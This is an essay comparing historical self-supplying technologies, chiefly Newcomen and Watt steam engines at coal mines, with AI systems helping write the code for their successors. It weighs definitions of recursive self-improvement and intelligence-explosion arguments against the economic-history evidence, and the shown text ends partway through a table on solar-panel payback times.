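# Technologies that first supplied their own inputs, and what they tell us about AI doing AI research

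## What it means for a technology to supply its own inputs

In a self-supplying loop, a technology's output goes into making or improving that same technology. The Newcomen engine, a steam pump that British mines began to install in the 1710s, is an early industrial example. It burned coal to pump water out of coal mines, and drier mines yielded more coal, some of which fueled the engine. AI is a recent example. Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's engineers now leave most of their programming to its AI model, Claude, including programming that goes into later versions of Claude.

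In both cases the machine helps produce something that it or its successor needs. More coal keeps an engine running and may make it cheaper to run, but it doesn't improve the engine. Better code, by contrast, can make the next Claude more capable, perhaps including at writing code.

The coal mine is a production loop, which yields more or cheaper inputs but doesn't necessarily make the technology better. A farmer who saves part of the wheat harvest as seed also runs a production loop, since next year's field may be larger but the wheat will be the same. In an improvement loop, the technology does part of the work of designing a better successor. For example, programmers use the current release of a code editor to write the next one. The editor catches some of their mistakes as they type, and the features they add speed up their work on the release after that.

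The economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek drew much the same line in a 2023 review, excerpted in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026). They separated machines that "self-replicate", because they have taken over production, from machines that "self-improve", because they have taken over research. They expected full automation of production to raise economic growth dramatically on its own, but were less sure that automating research alone would do so. The production loop is therefore not necessarily the weaker one.

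Loops of either kind are common. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that arguably most technologies show some feedback from output to input. Finding a loop therefore tells us little. The size of the feedback in each cycle matters more, as does whether it grows or shrinks from one cycle to the next.

### The arithmetic of a production loop

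Suppose a mine raises 100 tons of coal and burns 10 of them to power the engines that pump out its water, leaving 90 tons to sell. If the engines become twice as efficient, they can do the same pumping with 5 tons. The mine then has 95 tons to sell, a gain of 5.6%.

That is a modest gain from doubling efficiency, and the next doubling adds less. It cuts the fuel to 2.5 tons and raises sales from 95 to 97.5, a gain of 2.6%. The doubling after that adds 1.3%. A mine that burns a share *s* of its coal and then makes its engines *k* times as efficient can sell a share 1 − *s*/*k*. However large *k* becomes, the mine cannot sell more than the 100 tons it digs, so even an engine that burned nothing would bring a one-time gain of 11% over the original 90 tons.

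Energy analysts know this relation from work on energy return on investment (EROI), the ratio of the energy a source yields to the energy used to get it. Norway and Cavalié (2026), in *What Do EROIs Measure?*, give the share left for everyone else as (EROI − 1)/EROI. A ratio of 10 to 1 leaves 90%, and 20 to 1 leaves 95%. (They prefer to count the fuel a producer burns itself as a production loss instead of an investment, but the tonnage left to sell is the same either way.) The share changes little at high ratios but falls steeply below about 10 or 15 to 1, so the same improvement in efficiency raises sales far more at a mine that burns more of its own coal. If the mine burned half its coal, doubling engine efficiency would raise sales from 50 tons to 75, a gain of 50%.

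Real mines seem to have been on the flat part. Clark and Jacks, in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869*, put the coal that mines used for pumping and supplied to their miners at about 6% of costs. In a British parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard (1947), the minister responsible for fuel said that collieries consumed 6% of their output. The match is partly luck, because the first figure is a share of costs and the second a share of tonnage, but both suggest that 10% is somewhat high. At 6%, doubling engine efficiency adds about 3% to sales.

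The cost figures also show why this loop was weak. Miners' labour made up more than 42% of costs, returns on capital about 20% and payments to landowners about 9%. A steam pump could not cut coal or provide capital, and even free fuel would have left about 94% of the mine's costs unchanged. The strength of a production loop is limited by the share of its own inputs that the technology supplies, and the engine supplied only a small share.

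All of this assumes that the mine would be working anyway, but the engine's larger effect was probably to open seams that could not be worked without it. A seam that floods without a pump yields nothing, while even a very inefficient engine that burns 30 of every 100 tons mined leaves 70 tons to sell. This gain is much larger than any from better fuel economy, and the 11% ceiling does not apply to it. Its size depends on how much coal was out of reach and what it would have cost to reach it some other way.

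The size of this effect is disputed. Clark and Jacks recount that by the 1740s miners in the north-east of England had largely worked out the shallow seams, so getting more coal meant digging deeper, wetter shafts. Yet they argue that deeper coal cost only modestly more. Their evidence is the rent that landowners accepted, which averaged about a tenth of the price at the pithead. An owner who expected coal to become much more expensive to dig would have held out for more rent, or left the coal in the ground until the price rose. But this evidence starts in 1740, when Newcomen's engine was already a generation old. If deep coal cost only modestly more by then, the engine may have been one of the reasons.

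### Why early use often falls inside the supply chain

A pump that ran on coal found its early customers at coal mines, and there are ordinary reasons to expect this.

One factor is the price of the input. According to Clark and Jacks, the best north-eastern coal of the 1740s cost about 4.5 shillings a ton to extract but sold in London for about 23, mainly because shipping and taxes added about 17. An engine that wasted fuel could therefore pay for itself beside the pit but would have been too expensive to run in London. New technologies usually use their inputs inefficiently, so they tend to start where those inputs are very cheap.

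People inside the supply chain also put up with crude versions of a technology. A mine owner with water rising in the shaft will accept a bad engine because the alternative is a flooded mine. Similarly, by Anthropic's own account, many of its staff still thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025, when they were already adding it to the company's software. Outside customers might have been less forgiving, and they would have been less able to repair what they got.

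Another reason is that people who build a tool for their own work know what it has to do and notice quickly when it fails. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, applies this to AI companies, arguing that they have direct access to their own workflows and can generate the training data they need to automate them. Chip-making is harder for them to automate, partly because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice at other firms. This reason fits software better than steam, since Newcomen was an ironmonger, not a miner.

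Cheap fuel, patient users and familiar problems would bring a technology into its own supply chain even if the feedback were as weak as the fuel saving at a coal mine and growth did not speed up. Early self-use alone is therefore poor evidence that anything dramatic will follow.

### Good's argument and the three AI loops

Takeoff is the period in which AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Some writers have tried to define its speed by economic growth. In a 2018 essay excerpted in Cunningham's survey, the AI researcher Paul Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise.

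The case for a fast takeoff usually starts from an argument that the mathematician I. J. Good made in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. "Intelligence explosion" now commonly means an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

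Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the argument for an intelligence explosion tacitly relies on repetition. A first AI system builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on without humans, with each system better than the last at building AI systems.

Good's premises don't guarantee an explosion, because they establish that the machine can design a better one but not how much better, or how hard the next step will be. Suppose the first machine builds a successor 10% more capable, that successor manages a further 5%, the next one 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said it would, but capability levels off about 21% above the first machine's. If each step kept adding 10%, capability would compound without limit, at a speed that depended on how long each step took. The philosopher David Chalmers's "proportionality thesis" of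 2010, also in Cunningham's survey, would rule out the shrinking series. It holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This may be true, but it is an empirical claim and needs evidence.

Cunningham and colleagues object to Good's "unquestionably" because ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out, and because the loop may stall if it lacks something that intelligence does not supply, such as computing hardware or data.

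Good wrote about machine design in general. Forethought's essay divides the work of improving AI into three loops, which differ in what AI would have to do and in how long one round takes:

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay in each round | Kind of loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research and engineering at AI companies | Training a new model, about three months | Improvement |
| Chip technology | Research and design at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Fitting new technology into factories and printing new chips, many months | Improvement |
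| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, down to mining the raw materials | Building new factories, years | Production |

The last column is not from Forethought, and it matches the rows only loosely in places, because robots that build chip factories might well design better robots too. The rows follow the order in which Forethought expects AI to take over the work. Software comes first because it is entirely virtual and its rounds are short. Chip production comes last because it needs capable robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

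Forethought includes synthetic data, meaning training material that AI systems produce or select, in its software loop, along with training algorithms and every other improvement except more or better computing hardware. In an appendix to the essay, it acknowledges that the choice of three loops is somewhat arbitrary and that data generation could be a separate loop with a similar delay, though data that required physical experiments would take much longer. There is a case for separating data, since a model that generates training text is producing an input, much as a mine produces coal, and more text is not by itself a better design.

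The chip production loop could supply far more of its own inputs than the coal loop did. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) imagines robots that can build everything needed to make more robots and chips. Twice as many robots could then build twice as many, so growth could continue at a steady rate without any improvement in design. Newcomen's engine supplied a few per cent of what a mine needed, while these robots would supply nearly everything they need except raw materials. Forethought acknowledges that scarce materials might take more and more work to extract, but adds that innovation has more than made up for this in the past.

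### Competing meanings of "recursive self-improvement"

Writers on AI often call the improvement loop recursive self-improvement, or RSI, but they disagree about what the term means. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that people agree only that RSI involves some feedback from what models can do to how models improve. For some, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, any such feedback is enough. The researcher Nathan Lambert reserves the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote Anthropic's report, reserve it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy.

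Ord deliberately defines recursive self-improvement broadly enough to include cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon peter out. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, wants a much narrower definition. Lermen reads Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to popularise the term, as writing in 2008 about an AI that rewrites the algorithm it is running on. A company that sets thousands of AI systems to work researching its next model would be automating research, which Lermen considers a different thing with different consequences.

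Whether recursive self-improvement is happening now depends on which of these definitions is used, even when the facts about who writes the code are the same. If any feedback counts, it is happening, since Claude helps write the code for later Claudes, and by that standard something similar has been going on in most technologies for a very long time. Anthropic, using the strict sense, wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet".

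Autonomy and acceleration can also occur without each other. A fully autonomous loop whose gains shrank every round, like the series that levelled off at 21%, would meet Favaro and Clark's definition but not Lambert's. A laboratory where people still chose every research direction could in principle meet Lambert's but not Favaro and Clark's, if AI sped up the rest of the work enough. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term in their technical work and ask instead about "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning whether AI systems would be enough to speed up AI progress with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training hardware. A Newcomen engine that only saved fuel would fail an equivalent test after a few rounds, no matter how much of its own coal it helped to raise.

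## Steam engines and coal mines

In theory, using steam engines in coal mines could lead to more steam engines. The owner of a flooded pit installs a steam pump, which lets miners work deeper coal. More coal reaches the market, perhaps at a lower price, and someone else installs an engine because fuel is cheap. If each round of this loop had added more engines than the last, steam power would have driven its own growth. Enough figures survive to check most of these steps separately, and the weakest is the step from more engines to cheaper coal.

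### How the Newcomen engine worked

By the late seventeenth century, flooding was a serious obstacle to mining. Thomas Savery's engine, from around 1700, was the first steam device to offer any help. Steam filled a closed vessel, cold water on the outside condensed it, and atmospheric pressure then pushed mine water up into the partial vacuum. *The early diffusion of the steam engine in Britain, 1700–1800* (Nuvolari, Verspagen and von Tunzelmann, 2011) reports that this suction could lift water only about 20 feet, which was little use in a deep pit.

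Thomas Newcomen got round the limit by separating the engine from the pump. His engine had a beam that rocked like a seesaw. A piston hung from one end, inside an open-topped cylinder, and the rods of a pump far down the shaft hung from the other. Steam filled the cylinder while the piston was up. A jet of cold water then condensed the steam, leaving a partial vacuum, and the atmosphere pressed the piston down, which raised the rods and the water with them. The same engine could work in a deeper mine if the rods were made longer.

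The cold jet also made the engine very wasteful. It chilled the cylinder along with the steam, so at every stroke some of the fresh steam went into reheating the metal. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, puts the coal consumption of these engines at about 30 lb per horsepower-hour. (The paper has "per year", evidently a slip for "per hour".) A pound of coal holds roughly 12,000 British thermal units of heat, and a horsepower-hour of work equals about 2,545, so the engine turned around 0.7% of the energy in its coal into useful work.

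This hardly mattered at a coal mine. Bottomley (2024), in *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70*, describes the fuel there as "essentially free". Collieries raised a lot of small coal (dust and fragments) that was not worth transporting to distant customers but burned well enough under a boiler.

### Who installed the engines

The first Newcomen engine was probably built at a tin mine rather than a coal mine. Nuvolari and colleagues think it highly likely that it was built in 1710 at Wheal Vor in Cornwall, where coal was expensive. Other Cornish mines didn't begin to adopt the engine until the 1720s, after it had already spread in the Midlands coalfields. Coal prices seem to have determined where the engine survived, but not where it was first tried.

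The best evidence on what happened next is a list of eighteenth-century engines that the historians John Kanefsky and John Robey published in 1980 and Kanefsky has since extended. The version that Nuvolari and colleagues used has 2,279 engines. It records when and where each engine was built but not how long it ran, so an engine that moved to a second mine may appear twice. Some small engines are missing. Builders erected about a hundred engines up to 1733, or roughly 4 a year. The patent then expired, which ended royalties of up to £350 a year. Between 1734 and 1774 builders erected 442 Newcomen engines, about 11 a year. In the last quarter of the century they added 616 more, plus 479 of James Watt's improved engines, or about 42 a year for the two types together.

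Most early steam engines went to coal mines. Kanefsky's online database lists 22 engines dated 1750, of which 15 were at coal mines. Five more were at tin, copper and lead mines, one supplied water to London, and one pumped water at a Cornish country house. This is only one year, and because it is a round number, it probably includes some engines whose dates are uncertain. An older estimate, on the history website The Hopkin Thomas Project, places 70 of the 130 engines at work in 1775 at coal mines. The total looks far too low, since builders had erected more than 500 by then, but a share of just over half is believable. By 1870, according to figures from Kanefsky that Bottomley cites, coal mines had about 500,000 of the country's 2,065,000 horsepower of stationary steam engines, or 24%.

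These shares measure different things (engines built, engines working, horsepower), so the exact decline means little, but the direction is clear enough. Steam engines were used mostly in their own supply chain at first, and later mostly outside it. *The Steam Revolution* (2021) notes that until the 1780s engines did almost nothing except pump. When they drove machinery at all, they usually did it by pumping water up to turn a waterwheel. Turning a mill directly required smooth rotary motion, which came with James Pickard's crank, patented in 1780, and Watt's double-acting engine, patented in 1782, in which steam pushed the piston both ways.

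If the loop had been driving adoption, one might expect coal counties to have filled up with engines fastest. Nuvolari and colleagues tested the speed of adoption by fitting an S-shaped curve to the running total of engines in each county. In its simplest form the curve is

N = K / (1 + e^(−a(t − b)))

where N is the number of engines up to year t, K is the level at which the total flattens out, b is the year it reaches half of K, and a is the steepness. The time it takes to go from 10% to 90% of K is then (ln 81)/a. For Newcomen engines this averaged 68 years, and for Watt engines 18. On the simple curve, those averages correspond to early growth of about 6.5% and 24% a year.

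Newcomen engines spread more slowly in the coal counties than in Cornwall or Lancashire. They took about 70 years to spread in Northumberland, 75 in Durham, 81 in Derbyshire and 130 in Warwickshire. They took 42 years in Cornwall, which had to bring its coal in by sea, and 38 in Lancashire, where cotton mills adopted them late in the century. Even in the faster counties, adoption took about a working lifetime, and people have since cited this slow spread in arguments about AI.

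There are two reasons to be cautious about these numbers. First, Watt engines only appear from 1775 and the data stop in 1800, which leaves little time for a slow curve to show, and Watt's partner Matthew Boulton marketed them nationally while local craftsmen built most Newcomen engines. Second, percentage growth on an S-curve is highest at the start and falls from then on. A county that follows this curve shows no sign of an accelerating loop, but the formula rules out rising percentage growth in advance, so a decent fit is only weak evidence against it.

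The evidence supports the link from cheap coal to more engines. Nuvolari and colleagues compared the number of new engines across counties for 1775–1800, controlling for factors including coal output, waterwheels and local engineering skill. Among the 41 counties with recorded coal prices, each extra shilling a ton was associated with 0.7 fewer Newcomen engines. They also split all 84 counties at about 14 shillings a ton. Counties with expensive coal had 6.2 fewer Newcomen engines and 3.6 fewer Watt engines than otherwise similar counties with cheap coal. The Newcomen difference is large, since the average county gained only about seven of those engines in the period. These are correlations, and coal prices may be a proxy for other features of a coalfield, but we would expect this pattern if fuel costs mattered.

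### Whether the engines made coal cheaper

To complete the feedback loop, the engines also had to make coal cheaper, or at least keep its price from rising. In Clark and Jacks's figures, annual coal output rose twelvefold between the 1740s and the 1860s, or about 2.1% a year. But the price at north-eastern pitheads also rose, from 4.7 shillings a ton to 10.7. Prices in general rose by 57% over the period, so the real increase was about 45%.

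The real price of coal in London fell by about 40% because taxes and transport costs fell. Clark and Jacks estimate that productivity in mining itself rose by only 0.10% a year between the 1760s and the 1860s, against 3.1% in cotton textiles and 0.9% in iron and steel. They attribute the growth in coal output to a larger and richer population, new ways of smelting iron with coal, and the lower taxes and transport costs. The published version, *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1700–1869* (Clark and Jacks, 2007), extends the study back to 1700 and still concludes that demand was the main cause of the growth in output.

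However, a flat or rising price doesn't settle the matter. Perhaps better pumps and other inventions kept coal from becoming far more expensive as the shallow seams ran out. The historian Michael Flinn took this view, and wrote of an "unceasing flow of technical advances" in the mines.

Clark and Jacks use the low rents that landowners accepted to tell the two apart. To support their reading of those rents, they simulated a coalfield where the cost of digging rose steeply under the technology of the 1740s. Owners of the easy seams there would have charged about 3.5 shillings a ton. Actual rents averaged about a tenth of that.

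A cartel of coal owners, the Grand Allies, paid a "dead rent" of £300 a year from 1734 to 1776 to keep St Anthony's colliery near the Tyne out of production. An owner who expected coal to be much more valuable in a few decades would have been glad to wait without payment.

This is good evidence that improvements after about 1740 did not save the industry from soaring costs. It is much weaker evidence about the pump, which was in use well before then. Clark and Jacks concede that it is harder to analyse what would have happened if Britain had been unable to reach its deeper seams.

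The economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann, one of Nuvolari's co-authors, had earlier estimated that water and wind could have replaced every stationary steam engine in Britain in 1800 at an extra cost of 0.2% of national income. Bottomley objects that this assumes a substitute was always available. His examples come from nineteenth-century industry in Suffolk, but the objection seems at least as strong for coal mines. Mine owners could not move their pits to a river, and those without a stream nearby would have had to rely mainly on horses.

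Coal for pumping and for the miners made up a small share of mining costs, and better engines also did not soon reduce that share. In the north-east it was 7.1% in 1740–1799 and 7.8% in 1800–1830. A trade journal's figure for the whole of Britain in 1871 was 3.7%.

Coal may still have mattered a great deal to the economy. *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution* credits it with around 60% of the growth of European cities between 1750 and 1900. *Energy Transitions in the Long Run* finds that the switch from wood to coal changed population growth in English counties, but its data end in 1750, when the country had a few hundred steam engines at most. People burned most of this coal in hearths, salt pans, kilns and furnaces. The Soft Machines blog post *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels* argues that industrial heat drove England's move to coal more than steam engines did.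 Coal burned for heat may have made the country richer, but it didn't help pump water out of mines, so evidence that coal mattered to the economy is not necessarily evidence for the loop.

### Steam and economic growth

If the loop sped up the economy, the effect should appear in national growth. Crafts estimated how much steam added to the annual growth of British output per worker. He multiplied the growth in steam capital per worker by that capital's share of national income, then added the savings from cheaper steam power. From 1850 to 1870, for example, steam horsepower per worker grew by 5.2% a year and stationary engines earned 1.2% of national income. Multiplying the two gives 0.06 percentage points of growth a year, and falling costs added another 0.06.

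| Period | Growth in stationary steam horsepower per worker (% a year) | Added by stationary engines (points a year) | Added by railways (points a year) | Total from steam (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 4.3 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 3.9 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 4.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 5.2 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 3.9 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

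Steam contributed almost nothing to measured growth for the first 120 years after Newcomen. Its contribution peaked in 1850–1870. Crafts's national figures imply that output per worker was growing by a little over 1% a year in the mid-nineteenth century, so steam would have supplied about a third of that growth, mostly through railways.

The second column is the more direct test of the loop. If each round had strengthened the next, the growth rate of steam power would have kept rising. Instead it stayed between about 4% and 5% a year for a century and a half, with a modest rise after 1850 that then reversed. That steady growth took Britain from 5,000 steam horsepower in 1760 to more than 9 million in 1907.

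The number of engines built each year jumped after 1775, according to Kanefsky's list. By then Watt's engine was on the market and builders were starting to sell to cotton mills, so the jump coincided with the spread of steam engines beyond coal mines. Coal prices at the pithead were not falling at the time.

Bottomley thinks estimates like Crafts's are too low. The nineteenth-century horsepower figures rest partly on government factory returns, which he shows were unreliable. The 1870 return lists three silk works in Suffolk, but a trade directory from the year before lists fourteen silk mills. The return also gives a total of 47 horsepower for all the metal foundries in Suffolk, but 234 for those in Ipswich, a Suffolk town. Bottomley compiled his own census of the county's engines and found far more steam power than earlier estimates had, especially in manufacturing.

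If the same is true elsewhere, steam contributed more to growth than the table suggests, but this would not make the loop between steam engines and coal mines much stronger. Suffolk had no mines, so none of the engines Bottomley has added were part of that loop. Counting more engines of that kind would push the collieries' share of steam power in 1870 below 24%.

### Where the engine improved

Watt's main idea for improving the Newcomen engine, in the 1760s, was to condense the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot. He built his first successful full-size engine in 1775, once John Wilkinson's boring machine could make an accurate enough cylinder. According to Crafts, the change cut coal consumption from about 30 lb per horsepower-hour to 12.5. High-pressure steam cut it to about 5 lb by the mid-nineteenth century, and very high pressure to 2 lb by the early twentieth.

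Engineers at the time expressed this fuel efficiency as "duty", the number of pounds of water an engine could raise by one foot on a bushel of coal. For the 94 lb bushel used in Cornwall, Crafts's figures correspond to a duty of roughly 6 million for a Newcomen engine, 15 million for Watt's and 37 million for high-pressure engines.

Collieries seem to have had little to do with this progress. During the eighteenth century, builders put up 163 Newcomen engines and 20 Watt engines in Northumberland, 103 and 18 in Durham, and 75 and 56 in Cornwall. In London, where coal was expensive, Watt engines outnumbered Newcomen engines 77 to 44. The north-east had a long head start with Newcomen engines, which exaggerates the contrast. Still, the contrast fits the county comparison, where higher coal prices reduced the number of Newcomen engines but had no clear effect on the number of Watt engines.

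How much a colliery owner gave up by turning down a Watt engine depended on the price of coal. A 20-horsepower Newcomen engine running 6,000 hours a year would burn about 1,600 tons of coal, and a Watt engine of the same size about 670, a saving of roughly 940 tons. That saving would be worth almost £1,080 a year at 23 shillings a ton, the London price in the 1740s, but only £235 at 5 shillings, about the pithead price in the middle of the century.

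Even a fuel saving of £235 a year would have justified buying the better engine. Crafts gives a capital cost of £42 per horsepower for a Newcomen engine in 1760 and £56 for a steam engine in 1800, so the better engine would cost £280 more, and the fuel saving would cover that in little over a year. Boulton and Watt usually took a third of the saving as a royalty, which would extend the payback period to about two years. So cheap coal by itself doesn't quite explain why north-eastern collieries stuck with the old engine. Their choice makes more sense if they were burning small coal that nobody would buy, because then the fuel saved was worth almost nothing.

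Other improvers also did their best work where fuel cost money. John Smeaton greatly improved the Newcomen engine before Watt's condenser arrived, and according to The Hopkin Thomas Project, his best engines were at a London waterworks and a Cornish mine. Arthur Woolf pioneered high-pressure engines in Cornwall in the early nineteenth century, which Crafts links to the very high price of coal there. In Manchester, where coal was cheap, steam power cost textile mills £20.4 per horsepower per year in both 1800 and 1830. High-pressure engines only became worthwhile for the mills in the 1840s.

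This suggests that self-supplied fuel weakened the incentive to improve the engine, though that probably isn't the whole explanation. From 1811 Cornish mines published monthly reports of their engines' duty, so engineers there could see which designs worked and copy them. That practice might have raised efficiency even with cheaper coal. Textile mills also had reasons to wait that were unrelated to fuel prices. They needed smooth, regular motion, and Crafts notes that high-pressure steam was not economical for them until a better boiler was invented. Progress was not steady anywhere, either. *British engineering skills in the age of steam* (Kitsikopoulos, 2017) used records of fuel consumption to track the skill of engine builders through the eighteenth century and found that it improved unevenly.

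Coal mines also made a contribution that fuel figures don't measure. By buying a very inefficient engine for sixty years, they kept it in production and gave a generation of engineers the chance to learn how to build it. Nuvolari and colleagues describe a group of skilled builders that formed while the patent was in force, including Henry Beighton, who drew up a table of rules for proportioning the parts. Watt had worked only with models until he built several Newcomen engines in Scotland in the late 1760s and 1770s, where he learned how a full-size engine behaved. So the production loop at the pithead indirectly helped to bring about a better engine, even though the customers with most reason to want one were elsewhere.

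### Colliery railways

Pumping affected only the cost of getting coal to the surface. *Transportation Revolution and the English Coal Industry, 1695–1842* accepts that mining productivity hardly grew, but finds that productivity in shipping coal rose substantially. It also points out that carrying coal to the user often cost several times the pithead price. An engine that could move coal would therefore affect a larger share of the delivered price than one that only drained the pit.

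Some evidence suggests that cheaper transport led to more engines. *Transport networks and the adoption of steam engines in England and Wales* (Bogart, Bottomley and colleagues, 2017) matched 1,688 engines to a parish or town, and found that parishes close to a navigable river or canal in 1770 were more likely to install an engine over the next thirty years. Good roads also helped, but waterways had a much larger effect on the number of engines. The results are preliminary, and canal builders may have chosen places where industry was about to grow anyway. But the pattern fits with the effect of coal prices, since a horse could move around eighty times as much by barge as by wagon, so coal would have been cheaper near waterways.

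Steam played little part in those early waterways. It began to move coal in earnest in the 1810s, at the collieries. Middleton colliery near Leeds, which appears in Kanefsky's database with a Newcomen pump from about 1750, began hauling coal with steam locomotives in 1812. George Stephenson built his first locomotive for Killingworth colliery, north of Newcastle, in 1814.

Horses had become expensive to feed. Clark and Jacks give the price of oats as 2.0 shillings a bushel in the 1780s and 3.7 in the 1810s, and the price of hay rose by more than half. A locomotive, like a pumping engine, ran on coal, which the colliery already had. The direct saving also had a similar limit. Fodder made up about 6% of mining costs in the north-east in the early nineteenth century, so a colliery that got rid of every horse could save at most that much on feed.

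Customers could gain more, but how much depended on where they lived. In the 1860s, moving a ton of coal from a north-eastern pithead to a buyer in London cost 8.2 shillings, including 6.4 for sea freight. The journey to the port, loading, insurance and delivery in London together cost less than 2 shillings, so a faster wagonway could not lower the London price much. Inland towns without a canal stood to gain more.

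The locomotive's largest effects came after it spread beyond the collieries. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830, and by the early 1850s Britain had about 7,000 miles of track, much of it carrying passengers and goods unrelated to mining. Crafts puts the value of the railways in 1855 at 30% of a year's GDP. Railways account for 0.16 of the 0.20 percentage points that steam added to annual growth in 1830–1850, and 0.26 of the 0.38 in 1850–1870. After that, with the main lines finished and investment falling, their contribution dropped to 0.07.

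## Machine tools, breeder reactors and solar panels

A Newcomen engine helped mine the coal it burned, but it did not help build new engines. Other technologies come closer to reproducing themselves. Lathes cut parts for new lathes, robots assemble robots, solar panels can power the factories that make solar panels, and a breeder reactor makes more nuclear fuel than it consumes. For solar panels and breeder reactors, we can calculate how fast this loop could run if nothing else limited it, and compare that with what happened.

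### Wilkinson's boring machine

The cylinder of James Watt's engine was difficult to make. A Newcomen engine could work with a rough cylinder because a layer of water on top of the piston sealed the gaps. Watt wanted to keep the cylinder hot, so he couldn't use cold water as a seal, and steam escaped wherever the bore was out of round. According to Grace's Guide, an online history of British industry, Watt could make no practical progress until the ironmaster John Wilkinson produced accurate cylinders for him.

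Gun-founders had bored cannon for centuries when Wilkinson patented an improved method in 1774. About a year later he built a machine for boring engine cylinders at his Bersham works in Wales. Its cutting head travelled along a stiff iron bar that passed through the cylinder and rested on supports at both ends, so the cutter kept to a straight line even where the casting was uneven. A bar that may be the original survives, and its museum entry, Science Museum Group's *Cast iron boring bar and boring head*, credits the machine with unprecedented accuracy. Watt promised the engineer John Smeaton that a 72-inch cylinder would nowhere be out by more than the thickness of a thin sixpence.

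One of Watt's first commercial engines seems to have gone to Wilkinson himself, though accounts differ on the details. According to Spartacus Educational's *John Wilkinson*, in 1775 Matthew Boulton persuaded his partner Watt to build an engine with a 38-inch cylinder to blow air into Wilkinson's furnaces at New Willey in Shropshire. Boulton argued that neighbouring ironmasters would buy engines too if this one worked. The reference publisher EBSCO says Watt set up the engine in 1776 and counts it as the firm's third, while local historians count it as the second. The dates are consistent if Boulton and Watt agreed to build it in 1775 and started running it the next year.

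So Wilkinson's machine bored cylinders for engines, and one of those engines helped make the iron that cylinders and boring machines were made of. The loop later became more direct. Adam Matthew Publications' *Industrial Revolution*, a guide to the Boulton and Watt papers, records that the firm's first rotative engine outside its own works started at Wilkinson's Bradley ironworks in 1783. Later engines at Bradley drove machinery for boring and turning. If some of that machinery worked on engine parts, which seems likely, steam engines were by then powering the manufacture of steam engines.

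This was mostly a production loop. The engines supplied air for the furnace and power for the workshop, but they didn't make the next cylinder any rounder. Boring capacity also doesn't seem to have limited the number of engines for long. Builders put up only about 19 Watt engines a year in the last quarter of the century, and Wilkinson had a virtual monopoly on the cylinders for much of that time. If one ironmaster could keep up with nearly all the orders, more boring machines would not have led to many more engine sales. Finding new customers mattered more, and according to History of Information, Watt and Wilkinson hoped to sell engines beyond the mines, to drive bellows, forge hammers and rolling mills.

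### How toolmakers spread better methods

Machine tools had a larger effect through what their makers learned. In *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (1963), the economist Nathan Rosenberg studied the firms that built these tools and the industries that bought them. Guns, sewing machines and bicycles have little in common as products, but their makers all had to turn, drill, mill and grind metal to close tolerances. Because of this overlap, which Rosenberg called "technological convergence", a toolmaker who solved a problem for one industry could sell the solution to the others.

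The universal milling machine is a good example. In the early 1860s, workers at a Rhode Island musket factory were filing the spiral grooves of drill bits by hand. Joseph Brown, of the toolmaker Brown & Sharpe, designed a machine to cut the grooves. It could also cut many other shapes, and makers of sewing machines, locks and locomotives were soon buying it. Bresnahan (2019) applies Rosenberg's analysis of machine tools to computing and emphasises the shared pool of knowledge that builds up when competing suppliers learn from many customers.

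Machine tools also had an improvement loop, since toolmakers used them in their own workshops and a better milling machine could help build its successor. But it is hard to say how strong this loop was. McDougall (1966), in *Machine Tool Output, 1861–1910*, warned that measuring the American industry in this period poses a data problem "of formidable proportions". The Rhode Island case suggests that outside customers mattered even to the improvements, because the problem that led to the milling machine came from a gun factory.

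### Robots that assemble robots

A modern version of the same arrangement is the Japanese manufacturer FANUC, which has used robots to assemble other robots since the 1980s. Yet the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, counted about 553,000 new industrial robots worldwide in 2022, 541,000 in 2023 and 542,000 in 2024. About 4.7 million robots were in use at the end of 2024, 9% more than a year earlier.

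Very few of those 4.7 million robots work in robot factories, so manufacturers could probably expand a good deal before they ran short of robots to build robots. They did not expand, because orders were flat. If orders rose, manufacturers would also need more parts. A robot arm needs motors, electronics, castings and precision gears for its joints, and many robot makers buy the gears from specialist firms. Faster assembly would help little if those firms could not keep up.

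### The payback limit

Energy technologies allow a more exact calculation. A solar panel's energy payback time, *T*, is the number of years it needs to generate as much energy as it took to make. If all the electricity from *K* panels went to panel factories, the factories could make *K*/*T* new panels a year. A stock of panels that grows only on its own output can therefore grow at a rate of at most 1/*T* a year.

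In a year, 100 panels yield enough energy to make 50 more if their energy payback time is 2 years, but only 10 more if it is 10 years. If the payback time is *T* years and each new panel starts supplying energy to make more panels as soon as it is finished, the stock doubles in *T* × ln 2 years, or about 0.7 *T*.

| Payback time (years) | Growth limit (% a year) | Shortest doubling time (years) |
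|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 50 | 1.4 |
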